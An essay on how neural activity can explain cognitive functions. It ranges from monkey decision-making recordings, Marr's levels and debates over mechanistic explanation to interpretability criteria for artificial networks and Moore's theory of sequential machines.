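# Explaining cognition from neural activity: mechanisms inside the brain versus correlates of behaviour

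## The question and the ideas it rests on

Cognitive neuroscience studies how brains produce cognitive functions, such as deciding, remembering, imagining or keeping track of a direction. Much of the evidence is brain activity that rises and falls while a person or animal performs a task, and researchers disagree about how far such evidence explains these functions.

In an experiment that Roitman and Shadlen published in 2002, two rhesus monkeys watched a cloud of dots. Some of the dots drifted together to one side and the rest moved at random. When it was ready, the monkey looked at one of two targets to report the direction. Boahen (2013), in *BioE332 Lecture 2*, reprints the measurements, which show that the monkeys took about 0.8 seconds when none of the dots moved together and about 0.4 seconds when half of them did. While the monkeys decided, the experimenters recorded 54 nerve cells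 in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the cortex that is active when a monkey plans an eye movement. On average, these cells fired faster and faster as the choice came nearer, and their firing rate rose more steeply when the motion was stronger.

Someone watching the recording could therefore tell roughly how close the monkey was to deciding, but that wouldn't explain how the brain reaches the decision. The leading hypothesis is that it adds up noisy evidence over time until the total reaches a bound. A smooth climb in average firing fits that hypothesis, but it would also appear if firing stayed low on each trial and then jumped at a different time, such as 300 milliseconds on one trial and 500 on another, because averaging enough of these jumps produces a ramp. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer and colleagues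 (2015) compared the two models on single trials and found that jumps better described roughly three-quarters of the choice-selective cells. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues later recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and found a signal that rose unevenly on individual trials, much as accumulating evidence should.

*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) points out that in all the earlier work, a single eye movement reported both what the monkey decided and when, so nobody could tell whether the pattern in LIP came from the deciding or the reporting. The team trained monkeys to report the choice and its timing separately, and largely separate groups of neurons then represented them. This suggests that at least part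 of the pattern came from the reporting.

### Firing rates, tuning, correlates and decoding

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells at junctions called synapses and sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. Spikes come at irregular intervals, so experimenters usually repeat a trial many times, align the repetitions to an event such as the start of the motion, and average them. Steinemann and colleagues note that averaging suppresses whatever differs from one trial to the next. Those differences matter in a hard decision because they may explain why the animal chose left on one trial and right on another.

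Tuning is the way a neuron's firing rate depends on some feature of the world. In an early example, Horace Barlow found in 1953 that one type of cell in the frog's retina responds best to a small black disc moving quickly to and fro. An intact frog shown the same disc often turns, jumps and snaps, and Barlow called the cells "bug detectors". The vision scientist David Marr retells the example in the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (Marr (1982), *The Philosophy and the Approach*).

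Both the frog's cell and the climbing activity in LIP are neural correlates, meaning neural activity that varies reliably with a stimulus, a behaviour or a reported mental state. Calling activity a correlate does not imply anything about what it does.

Decoding uses a statistical model to predict a variable from recorded neural activity that correlates with it. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes the simplest case, in which a subject sees a picture of either a cat or a dog. The decoder multiplies each measured response by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "cat" if the total passes a threshold. The experimenter chooses the weights that work best on one batch of data, then tests them on new data. If the decoder still does better than chance, the recorded region contains information that distinguishes the two pictures.

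Decoding whether someone saw a cat or a dog from a region's activity doesn't by itself show that the region separates the two categories. Any two pictures produce different patterns even in the retina, where responses to cats in general and dogs in general are thoroughly mixed. To show that a region separates them, the experimenter has to train the decoder on some cats and dogs and test it on others. Even a decoder that passes this test usually infers the stimulus from brain activity, whereas a model of what the brain does has to go from stimulus to activity. As Kriegeskorte and Douglas put it, "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation." They call decodable activity a "representation" only if its function is to convey information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

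### Marr's three levels

Marr at first believed that neurons could explain how the brain works. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, as a memory device for motor skills. The theory disappointed him because, even if it was right, it did not tell anyone how to program a mechanical arm. He had the same objection to a celebrated discovery by Charles Gross and colleagues of cells in the monkey's cortex that respond to the sight of a hand. Marr reasoned that if this finding explained how the brain recognises hands, people should have been able to write a program that does it, and they could not. He concluded that neurophysiology describes how cells behave but does not explain their behaviour.

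He thought the missing piece was a distinction between three levels at which one can understand any machine that processes information. Two adding machines from *Pondering computation in the real world*, an essay by the neuroscientist Adam Shai, illustrate the levels. One is an electrical circuit called a half adder, with two switches for the numbers to add (each 0 or 1) and two lights that show the answer in binary. The other is a wooden machine in which marbles roll over a row of see-saw toggles and tip them from side to side.

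| Level | Question | Marble machine | Half adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it work out, and why that? | The sum of two numbers | The sum of two numbers |
| Algorithm and representation | In what form does it hold the numbers, and what steps does it take? | Binary; a marble tips a toggle from 0 to 1, or from 1 back to 0 with a carry to the next toggle | Binary; the ones light goes on if exactly one switch is on, the twos light if both are |
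| Implementation | Which physical parts do it? | Wood, marbles, gravity | Switches, wires, voltages |

The machines match on the top row and differ on the bottom one. The middle row is less clear-cut, because both use binary, but the marble machine handles its marbles one at a time while the circuit produces both digits at the same time. Marr's example of a single algorithm in two kinds of hardware is a child who adds from right to left, carrying where necessary, and a shop's cash register that does the same with transistors.

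The "why" in the top row matters too. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what we expect of shopping. Buying nothing costs nothing. The total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether we split them into two piles and pay for each separately. Returning an item cancels its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions define addition. He considered this top level the critical one, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

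For the monkey, the computational level is the problem of judging noisy motion quickly and accurately. Accumulation to a bound and a sudden jump are rival proposals for the algorithm. The LIP cells belong to the implementation level, and the averaged ramp in their firing fits either algorithm.

Researchers now use the same scheme for artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many simple connected units that learn from data. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of three claims about one language model, each at a different level: it completes sentences grammatically, it first finds the subject and then matches the verb to it, and a particular set of units encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. The top level can be informative even when the model's internal workings are unknown. *Levels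 of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reasons that because such models learn by predicting the next piece of text, they should do better when the right answer is a common string. OpenAI's GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. This result fits the prediction about behaviour but doesn't show what GPT-4 does internally when it counts.

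### Shai's argument

Shai came to this gap as an experimenter. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a doctorate from Caltech, more than a decade of work on the neural basis of intelligent behaviour, and his present post at Simplex, a research organisation he co-founded. In January 2022 he published an essay on the online forum LessWrong under the title *What do we mean when we say the brain computes?*

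It begins with the single neuron, where the meaning of "compute" is clear. Signals arrive at the synapses, and the cell combines them and either fires a spike or doesn't. Ion channels in the cell's membrane determine how it combines the signals, and cells with different channels compute different functions. Shai mentions a finding that human cortical neurons can compute "exclusive or", the rule that turns on the half adder's ones light when exactly one switch is on.

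The method is to identify the input, identify the output, and describe how one becomes the other. For the whole brain, the input is what reaches the senses, and the output is the nerve activity that drives muscles, vocal cords, heart and gut. Between them is something like a very large recurrent network, one whose units feed back on each other. Shai calls this the Standard View, though a plainer name is the input-output account.

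He grants it several strengths. It is compatible with a brain of any complexity, and the brain has some 80 billion neurons, about 10,000 synapses on each, and processes that take from a millisecond for a spike to minutes for lasting changes in a synapse. It also fits evolution. Natural selection acts on what an animal does in its environment, so rearranging a brain while keeping its input-output behaviour exactly the same would hardly change the animal's fitness, apart from the effect of any change in energy use. It is also a sound guide for building a self-driving car, because the builder should reward the right behaviour.

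Shai then considers a person sitting still in a dark room, with almost no sensory input or muscle output. This person can still imagine an elephant in a pink dress that dances the Macarena while reciting the Russian alphabet, and can then swap its trunk for a snake. Shai calls this the most astonishing fact about human brains. He reports that when he raises it with colleagues, they tend to say either that quiet thinking ultimately serves later behaviour or that it is a by-product of optimising the brain for behaviour. Either may well be true, but both explain how the capacity came to exist, and Shai was asking how it works.

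Shai makes the same point more gradually with a theory of how the neocortex evolved. The neocortex is the outer sheet of the brain, which most neuroscientists hold responsible for distinctively human thought. In this theory, the first brains had only reflexes. Side branches grew that adjusted the reflexes, then further branches grew that adjusted those adjustments, eventually producing the neocortex. Shai likes the theory, but he doubts that after enough layers it still helps to regard the result as a modified reflex.

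He says he can only sketch an alternative. He thinks neuroscientists should find the structure in neural activity that explains a cognitive function, and map activity to cognition well enough that one could apply the same map to an artificial network and explain its cognition too. A list of which LIP cells fire in which monkey fails this last condition, because an artificial network has no LIP. "A running total of evidence that triggers a choice at a bound" at least has the right form, since one can look for a running total in any network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues have since carried out a search of this general kind in the type of network behind current language models, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

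### The objections

Several readers thought that Shai had argued against a position nobody holds. One wrote that brains and computers don't just map inputs to outputs, because both have internal states that change. The Standard View, as Shai seemed to describe it, is a function *f*: *I* → *O* from possible inputs to possible outputs. A realistic machine is at the very least a function *f*: *I* × *S* → *O* × *S*, which takes an input and a current state and returns an output and a new state. If the input is constant, as in the dark room, the new state still depends on the old one, so the states keep changing, possibly in very complicated ways, and nothing about the case is astonishing. Another commenter added that a capacity that evolved for finding food or mates may develop beyond that purpose, so that people end up thinking about the zeta function.

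Shai agreed with most of this. His essay had already said that the Standard View allows for memory and feedback. He replied that a view can be compatible with thought in a dark room without explaining it.

Shai is right on that point. A digital clock shut in a drawer also has internal states that change without input, and knowing this doesn't explain how it keeps time. The commenters' formula, which includes *S*, is true of the clock, the brain and the marble machine. But it also somewhat weakens Shai's case. Suppose somebody specified which patterns of brain activity are the states, which state follows which, and why that sequence amounts to imagining an elephant. That would be the explanation Shai is asking for, and it would still have the form *f*: *I* × *S* → *O* × *S*. His complaint applies better to researchers who don't specify *S* than to input-output descriptions in general.

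It is hard to judge from the essay how many researchers do leave it blank. One commenter asked where the Standard View came from and said the post would be more substantial if it cited actual neuroscientists. Shai's evidence is mostly conversations, including one with an established professor who wished him luck with his wondering and said he would go on publishing in *Science*. Shai admits in one footnote to some strawmanning, and in another that his own papers sit wholly within the Standard View. Marr had already been asking for representations and algorithms forty years earlier. It seems fairer to treat the Standard View as a working habit than as a doctrine.

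### What "internally realised" means

The essay ends by calling for neural structure that is "internally realized", a phrase Shai left undefined. His later comment under *Pondering computation in the real world* gives the best clue to what he meant. He observes that researchers who say a neuron or an artificial unit stands for a cat have always relied on their knowledge of the inputs. They show pictures and see what fires. When a person closes their eyes and thinks of a cat, there is no picture to check against and no one inside the head to check, so whatever makes the activity a thought about a cat must be present without either.

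As a working definition, internally realised structure consists of states of neural activity, and transitions between them, that an investigator can identify without labels taken from the current stimulus or movement. Suppose you watched three of the marble machine's toggles without seeing the marbles or knowing what the machine was for. You would eventually notice that, while marbles arrive one at a time at the ones place, the toggles cycle through eight combined settings in a fixed order. Calling those settings "zero" to "seven" is a further step, and philosophers dispute whether the numbers belong to the machine or only to the person reading it.

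## What an explanation of a cognitive function has to supply

Shai and his commenters disagreed about whether the input-output account explains thinking in a dark room, but they said little about what an explanation has to contain. Philosophers of science have argued about that for decades, mostly using examples from biology, and psychologists and neuroscientists have since joined in. They disagree mainly about how much an explanation has to include about the brain and whether research should start from the brain or from behaviour.

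### Mechanisms

Biologists usually explain something by describing the mechanism that produces it. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce a regular change from starting conditions to finishing ones. The entities are parts, such as neurons or molecules, and the activities are what those parts do, such as binding, bending or firing. The philosopher of science William Bechtel similarly defines a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation.

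For example, when an electrical pulse reaches the end of a nerve fibre, the change in voltage pushes on positive charges in a protein in the cell's membrane. Part of the protein rotates and a pore opens. The charges lining the pore let sodium ions flow in, which raises the voltage at the end of the fibre. Each step causes the next. If someone draws a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow has to stand for an activity that can be named, or the explanation has a gap.

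The description doesn't have to go down to physics. Machamer and colleagues observe that each field stops at parts it considers unproblematic, and that neurobiologists in 1999 rarely went below molecules. They also distinguish a *schema*, such as "DNA makes RNA makes protein", which omits details that researchers could fill in, from a *sketch*, which omits details that nobody knows yet.

The history of that schema shows how a sketch can go wrong. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed the energy source and where in the cell the work took place, but it had no step that put the amino acids, the protein's building blocks, in the right order. James Watson's 1954 diagram had such a step. He supposed that RNA had holes of different shapes and that each amino acid dropped into the hole that fitted it. This could have worked, but it isn't how cells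 make proteins. The RNA at the site where proteins are made turned out to be very similar across species, so its holes were unlikely to differ enough to produce all the different proteins those species make.

Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls a model like Watson's a "how-possibly" model, because it describes one way to produce the phenomenon. An explanation has to be a "how-actually" model. Likewise, an artificial network that judges moving dots as well as a monkey is only a how-possibly model of the monkey until somebody checks what happens inside the monkey.

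Craver also argues that good predictions don't make an explanation. Ptolemy's astronomy predicts where the planets will appear in the night sky, but nobody thinks that its circles upon circles explain why planets move. Craver's main example is closer to the brain. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike in a squid's giant nerve fibre. Their term for the potassium current was

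*I* = *g* *n*⁴ (*V* − *V*ₖ),

where *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *V*ₖ is the voltage at which the current stops, *g* is the greatest possible conductance, and *n* is a number between 0 and 1 that changes with voltage. The model accounts for many electrical features of neurons in many species. Even so, Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they hadn't explained the spike, because they didn't know what went on in the membrane to make the equations true. Biologists later found potassium channels made of four subunits, each of which senses voltage, which fits the fourth power of *n* rather well. Craver's view is that discoveries about the underlying parts gradually turned the model into an explanation.

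Craver argues that even someone who only wants predictions has reason to want an explanation, because it also lets you predict what will happen when conditions change. He illustrates this with an experiment by Daniel Povinelli, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless, they kept doing this. They had apparently learned a rule that predicted success without understanding the trap.

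In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if it meets two conditions. Its variables must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism behind it, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts.

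In a simple accumulation model of how the monkeys judged moving dots, a running total *x* changes at each moment by *R* − *L*. *R* and *L* are the firing rates of cells in the middle temporal area, a visual region, that respond most to rightward and leftward motion respectively. The monkey chooses right when *x* reaches a bound *B*, and left when it reaches −*B*. Even if these equations predicted every choice and reaction time, Kaplan and Craver would still ask what *x* is in the brain. Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, answers that *x* corresponds to activity in LIP, and presents the model as a comparatively well-specified neural mechanism.

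That seems generous. Activity in LIP changes roughly as *x* should, but the requirement also includes causal relations, which a match between two curves can't establish. Latimer and colleagues also reported jumps in LIP activity, and So and colleagues reported separate groups of neurons for choice and timing, which makes it less certain that the activity is a running total.

### Which parts belong to a mechanism

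Most parts of a brain contribute little to any one function. In 2007, Craver proposed a test for finding the relevant ones, which he called mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich explain it in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* with a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. A touch-sensitive neuron belongs to the mechanism if it is part of the worm, some change to its firing changes the backing up, and some change to the backing up changes its firing. In practice, you silence the neuron and see whether the worm still backs up, and you also touch the worm and see whether the neuron fires.

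Several critics called the test incoherent. The test draws on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, in which you find out whether A causes B by changing A alone and watching B. But the worm's backward movement consists of the activity of its neurons and muscles, so nobody can change the movement alone and see what happens to the neurons.

Craver and colleagues agree that a whole can't cause its own parts to do anything, and they redescribe the experiments by treating the phenomenon as a process that starts with an input, the touch, and ends with an output, the movement. Touching the worm shows that the input affects the neuron, and silencing the neuron shows that the neuron affects the output. Both are ordinary causal experiments, and together they show that the neuron is on a causal path between touch and movement.

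The new version also requires the two experiments to match, which helps exclude the heart from an explanation of decision-making. The heart seems to pass the original test, because a hard decision may quicken a monkey's pulse and stopping its heart will certainly stop it deciding. But these experiments don't match, because a slightly faster pulse is a very different change from a stopped heart.

*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, by Baumgartner and Casini, rejects the new version too. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that the new version escapes the charge of incoherence only by turning "being part of a mechanism" into "lying on a causal path". That would be a loss for anyone who wants a theory of parts and wholes, but an experimenter who wants to know which neurons the worm uses could accept it.

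The revised test is harder to apply to a person who sits in a dark room and imagines an elephant, because the test requires an input and an output for the neurons to lie between. An experimenter could use the instruction "imagine an elephant" as the input and the person's later report as the output. But the neurons used to understand the instruction or produce the report would then pass the test too, and further experiments would have to separate them from the neurons used to imagine the elephant.

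### Mechanisms in name only

Hommel (2019) complains in *Pseudo-mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* that researchers promise mechanisms far more often than they provide them. To explain how a car moves, you have to say that the engine turns energy into motion, the transmission passes the motion on, and the wheels push against the road. That account covers both petrol and electric cars. Hommel finds that many explanations in psychology and neuroscience instead only categorise the phenomenon or name a brain area that is active when it occurs.

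Some of these explanations are circular. Psychologists say that certain sights attract more attention because of their "salience", which means their power to attract attention. Other explanations are based on real discoveries. People can work out what someone else believes, for instance that a person who was out of the room when an object was moved still thinks it is in the old place. When they do this, a brain area called the right temporoparietal junction becomes active. Hommel objects that this activity doesn't explain the ability unless we also know something about how the area works, such as what inputs it receives and what it does with them.

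Hommel says much the same about mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers take them to explain imitation. Hommel thinks that neurons linking seeing with doing had to exist, because people can copy what they see, and that the open questions were where these neurons are and what they compute. This goes a little too far, because one group of cells could respond only to seeing an action and another only to performing it, with the link lying in the connections between them. The discovery that single cells do both was therefore more informative than Hommel allows, though it doesn't explain how people imitate.

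Theories that don't mention the brain can have the same fault. In 1931 the psychologist C. W. Telford noticed that people respond more slowly when one trial follows closely on another. In hundreds of later studies, researchers traced the delay to the stage at which people select a response. According to Hommel, they didn't ask why this stage is easier to overload than the others.

Craver uses "filler terms" for words that hide gaps in an explanation, such as "encode", "process" and "represent". These words are harmless as placeholders for future work, but they cause problems when people forget that they are placeholders.

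Van Bree is less critical of such findings and calls them "premechanistic". In language research, for example, brain imaging might link four regions to the sounds of words, their identity, their grammar and their meaning. Stimulating each region could then show that it matters for its own task, and precise timing measurements could show the order in which the regions work. These findings would help researchers decide where and when to look, but they wouldn't explain how the neurons in those regions process "dog" rather than "cat".

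Part of the confusion comes from the word "mechanism". *Causation in neuroscience* (Ross and Bassett, 2024) distinguishes three uses of it. The narrow use covers small parts that physically push, bind or block each other, described in great detail, as in an ion channel. The broad use covers nearly any causal system, including networks that span the brain, and even the fact that one area influences an outcome. The third use isn't causal.

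These differences affect publishing. According to The Transmitter's *What are mechanisms?*, journals often require "mechanistic insights", but editors can't say exactly what this means, and reviewers disagree about whether a paper has any.

Neither causal use works well for explaining cognition. The narrow one would exclude almost any account of how a monkey decides, and an explanation in terms of ion channels could never apply to an artificial network. The broad one would include a study that damages an area and finds that decisions get worse, which is the kind of finding Hommel complains about. Bechtel's definition works better because it sets no limit on the size of the parts but requires an account of what they do and how they fit together. Ross and Bassett would add that philosophers who use such definitions have often favoured small-scale detail, and the sodium pore example seems to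 support this criticism.

### Explanations without neurons

Some philosophers reject the demand to map a model onto the brain. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, considers psychological models of abilities such as recognising and categorising objects. Such a model might contain a store of remembered examples and a process that compares each new object with them. Neither has to match a separate part of the brain, because the store could be spread over many regions and the same neurons could take part in both storing and comparing. Weiskopf calls these models non-mechanistic but argues that they can still meet the standards for a good explanation.

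Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, makes a related case from neuroscience itself. Some computations turn up again and again in nervous systems. One of them is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is its own input divided by the combined input to a group of neurons, plus a constant:

*response* = *d* / (*σ* + sum of all *d*).

Suppose three cells receive inputs of 10, 20 and 30, and *σ* is 5. The first cell's response is 10/(5 + 10 + 20 + 30), or about 0.15. If the light gets brighter and all the inputs double, its response is 20/(5 + 20 + 40 + 60), or 0.16. The response therefore depends mostly on the cell's share of the total input and only slightly on the overall brightness. Neuroscientists have proposed normalisation in systems as different as the fly's sense of smell and the monkey's visual cortex, and different cellular machinery can carry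 it out. Chirimuuta concludes that normalisation is explained by the efficient coding it allows, and that the machinery adds little to the explanation.

The mechanists reply that a model like this is a sketch. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, holds that a computational model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that it describes the mechanism responsible. On this view, Weiskopf's memory store is a placeholder for a mechanism that someone still has to describe.

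The mechanists are right about one important kind of case, where different theories predict the same behaviour. If accumulation to a bound and a sudden jump predict the same choices and reaction times, only something inside the monkey can make one true and the other false. A psychologist who says the monkey accumulates evidence is therefore making a claim about its brain, even if the theory never mentions neurons.

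They are less convincing when they treat every omission as a gap. Normalisation omits the cellular machinery because it varies between systems, and researchers can describe it separately for each one. Normalisation is therefore a schema in Machamer and colleagues' sense. In their example, a computer running a program that works out a protein from a DNA sequence follows the same schema as the cell, although it is a very different kind of mechanism.

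Shai's proposal needs a schema of this kind, and an account of which parts of a brain and of an artificial network carry it out.

Chirimuuta is also right that efficiency explains something. It can explain why so many circuits normalise their inputs, but not how any one of them does it. Marr already asked for this kind of "why" at his computational level, and he didn't think that it made the levels below unnecessary.

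Hommel and van Bree take intermediate positions. Hommel counts a purely functional theory as mechanistic if it specifies the representations and the processes that work on them. Van Bree asks for an algorithm and evidence about which parts of the brain carry it out. Hommel's standard seems right for a theory that might apply to many systems, and van Bree's seems right for the claim that a particular brain works as the theory describes.

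### Behaviour first or brain first

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argues that neuroscientists have become so good at recording and manipulating neurons that they neglect the behaviour they want to explain. It says researchers should usually begin by carefully analysing behaviour, work out which component processes and algorithms the behaviour requires, and then look for those in the brain.

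Krakauer and colleagues' best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in complete darkness. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to turn this delay into a location. Signals from the two ears travel along nerve fibres of different lengths to a set of cells, and each cell fires only when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear 0.1 milliseconds early, the cell that fires is the one whose left fibre delays the signal 0.1 milliseconds more than its right fibre. The location of the active cell therefore indicates the direction of the sound. Later experiments largely confirmed this mechanism in owls, and Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone would have discovered it from recordings and anatomy alone.

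Gerbils, like owls, locate sounds by the difference in when a sound reaches each ear, but they use a different algorithm. Krakauer and colleagues present this as further support for starting with the problem, since both animals solve the same one. The example also shows the limits of that approach, because analysing the problem produced a good hypothesis, but only studies of the two brains could show that it was right for owls and wrong for gerbils.

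Patients with Parkinson's disease move slowly because they lose cells that produce dopamine, but this doesn't explain why a lack of dopamine slows movement. Behavioural experiments suggested that patients lose some of their implicit motivation to move fast, because they weigh effort against accuracy in a skewed way. Researchers then designed similar experiments for mice and found cells whose activity rises and falls with the vigour of a movement. When they suppressed these cells, the mice moved with less vigour. This result would have been hard to interpret without the earlier work on patients.

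Krakauer and colleagues also cite a study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated computer chip that ran three old video games. The methods fell far short of revealing how the chip worked, which Jonas and Kording already knew. But as Krakauer and colleagues point out, the "behaviour" in that study was ten seconds of each game with nobody playing. They expect that better data would also have failed without a hypothesis about what the chip was doing, which may be true, but the study didn't test it.

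In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, Buzsáki (2020) argues that explanations should start from the brain. The essay was written in 2001 and published later with a new introduction. Buzsáki criticises neuroscientists for taking words such as "attention", "emotion" and "imagination" from philosophy and everyday psychology and then searching the brain for whatever corresponds to them. These words may not pick out separate things in the brain. They also invite circular explanations, such as saying that we remember because we have memory.

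Buzsáki imagines an experiment on greed. People do a task that is supposed to make them greedy, and three brain areas become active. Even if the experimenters rule out changes in heart rate, breathing and so on, someone else can say the task measured selfishness, meanness or acquisitiveness, and no measurement of the brain will settle who is right. Buzsáki had seen this happen with theta, a rhythm in the hippocampus that researchers had linked to dozens of psychological terms without agreeing on any.

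The proposed remedy is to start with brain mechanisms and derive a new vocabulary for behaviour from them. Buzsáki suggests recording many neurons at once and trying to predict each neuron's spikes in two ways, from the animal's behaviour and from the activity of the other neurons. If the animal's position predicts a cell's spikes much less well than the other neurons' activity does, then position leaves out something that affects these cells' firing, perhaps a smell or a past experience.

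This measure is useful, and predicting a neuron's activity from other neurons needs no labels for the stimulus or the movement, so it might help identify structure realised inside the brain. But the measure only shows that a label is incomplete, without supplying a better one, and neurons can predict each other simply because they share an input.

In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) reply that Buzsáki is unfair to psychology, because psychologists don't just take over everyday words. (Poeppel also co-wrote *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*.) Speech researchers, for example, have broken speech into units such as syllables and the smaller features that distinguish one sound from another. They have tested these units against evidence from many languages, children's learning and brain injuries, and neuroscientists have since found brain activity that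 corresponds to some of them.

Poeppel and Adolfi also doubt that anyone starts from the brain alone. In their reversed version of the owl example, neuroscientists first find cells whose incoming fibres vary systematically in length and delay, and then ask what the cells are for. Poeppel and Adolfi argue that these neuroscientists would have had little reason to measure the lengths and delays so carefully unless they already suspected that the cells were involved in locating sounds. They find the same pattern in Buzsáki's own writing, where he introduces a psychological idea, describes the neurons, and then returns to the idea in more detail. They call this the "implementation sandwich".

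They are persuasive about how neuroscientists work, but the psychological ideas on either side of the sandwich could still be wrong, as Buzsáki worried. Hommel gives an example that supports his worry. Psychologists spent decades sorting memory into more and more systems, and some now think a separate memory system may not exist. A theory of the function can guide brain research and still need revising because of what that research finds.

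Buzsáki disagrees with Poeppel and Adolfi less than their titles suggest. He now agrees that new recording technology can't solve the field's problems without theory, and they accept that working outwards from the brain has produced results. The marble machine shows why both approaches are needed. You can discover the cycle of settings by watching its toggles, but to find out that it adds, you have to know something about what people use it for.

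### Five questions for the evidence

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare findings from brains and artificial networks. The paper is for researchers who try to explain what happens inside artificial networks, and it draws many of its lessons from neuroscience. Each of its five questions separates a common finding from a stronger conclusion that people often draw from it.

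| Question | Not enough on its own | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right object to study? | A clear result at one scale, such as single cells | Evidence from the scales above and below |
| Does the system use the information? | A decoder can recover it | Changing the information changes later activity or behaviour as expected |
| What role does the part play? | Disrupting the part disrupts the behaviour | Effects that appear where and when a specific role predicts, and are absent elsewhere |
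| How do the roles fit together? | A list of parts and their roles | Disturbing different parts and pathways while measuring the activity between them |
| What stays the same across conditions? | A result from one animal, task or network | The same organisation in other conditions, individuals or networks |

Studying cells one at a time can miss what they do together. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, researchers could still decode features of a task after they left out the neurons that were individually selective for those features. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on that unit.

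Information can be present without being used. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models can also encode grammatical properties that they don't need for the task they learned.

Working out a part's role is harder than showing that the part matters. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so researchers can't infer from its effect what the region itself contributes. In artificial networks, by contrast, removing a component may make it look less important than it was, because later components can partly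 make up for the loss.

An experiment on mice shows what it takes to establish organisation. While a mouse waits to move, activity on both sides of a motor region predicts which movement it will make. Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. Apparently, each side can hold the plan and restore it to the other. Neither result alone would have shown this.

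Hu and colleagues warn that the answer to any of the five questions may depend on how researchers measure, as with the averaged ramp in LIP. They don't set a pass mark or a fixed order for the questions, and they expect researchers to return to earlier ones as they learn more. They do ask researchers to define the phenomenon precisely at the start, as Krakauer and colleagues would. But if the definition rests on a category like greed, a study could answer all five questions well and still be about the wrong thing.

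The question about what stays the same comes closest to what Shai asked for. In some artificial networks, the algorithm stays much the same through training and across networks of different sizes, while the components that carry it out change, so an explanation in terms of the algorithm would apply more widely than a list of components. But a description can also stay the same because it contains so little detail, as with "it turns inputs into outputs", which is true of every brain and every network.

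## What behaviour alone can prove about internal structure

Barn owl researchers had to look inside the brain to confirm their hypothesis. Mathematicians have worked out exactly how much an experimenter can learn about a simple machine from its behaviour alone.

Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* describes thought experiments in which an experimenter can choose a machine's inputs and read its outputs but can't open it. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states and fits the formula from Shai's commenters, *f*: *I* × *S* → *O* × *S*. If two machines produce the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, then almost by definition no experiment of this kind can tell them apart. The more useful part of the theory covers what the experimenter can still work out.

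Suppose a machine receives a string of 0s and 1s and shows whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Two states are enough, and the machine starts in E:

| State | Output | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | even | E | O |
| O | odd | O | E |

Another machine does the same job with four states, starting in A:

| State | Output | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
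|---|---|---|---|
| A | even | A | B |
| B | odd | B | C |
| C | even | C | D |
| D | odd | D | A |

If the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, the first machine goes through O, O, E, O and the second through B, B, C, D. Both show "odd, odd, even, odd", and their outputs match on any other input too. You could build the second machine from two toggles of Shai's marble machine by hiding the twos toggle from the user. The hidden toggle still tips back and forth, but it doesn't affect anything the user sees.

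You can find redundant states by first grouping the states by their outputs, which puts A with C and B with D. You then check whether the members of each group always move to the same group on the same input. After a 1, A moves to B and C moves to D, which are in the same group. B and D pass the check as well, so merging each pair gives the two-state machine. If a pair had failed, you would have split its group and checked again. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) dates this procedure to work by Huffman and Moore in the 1950s.

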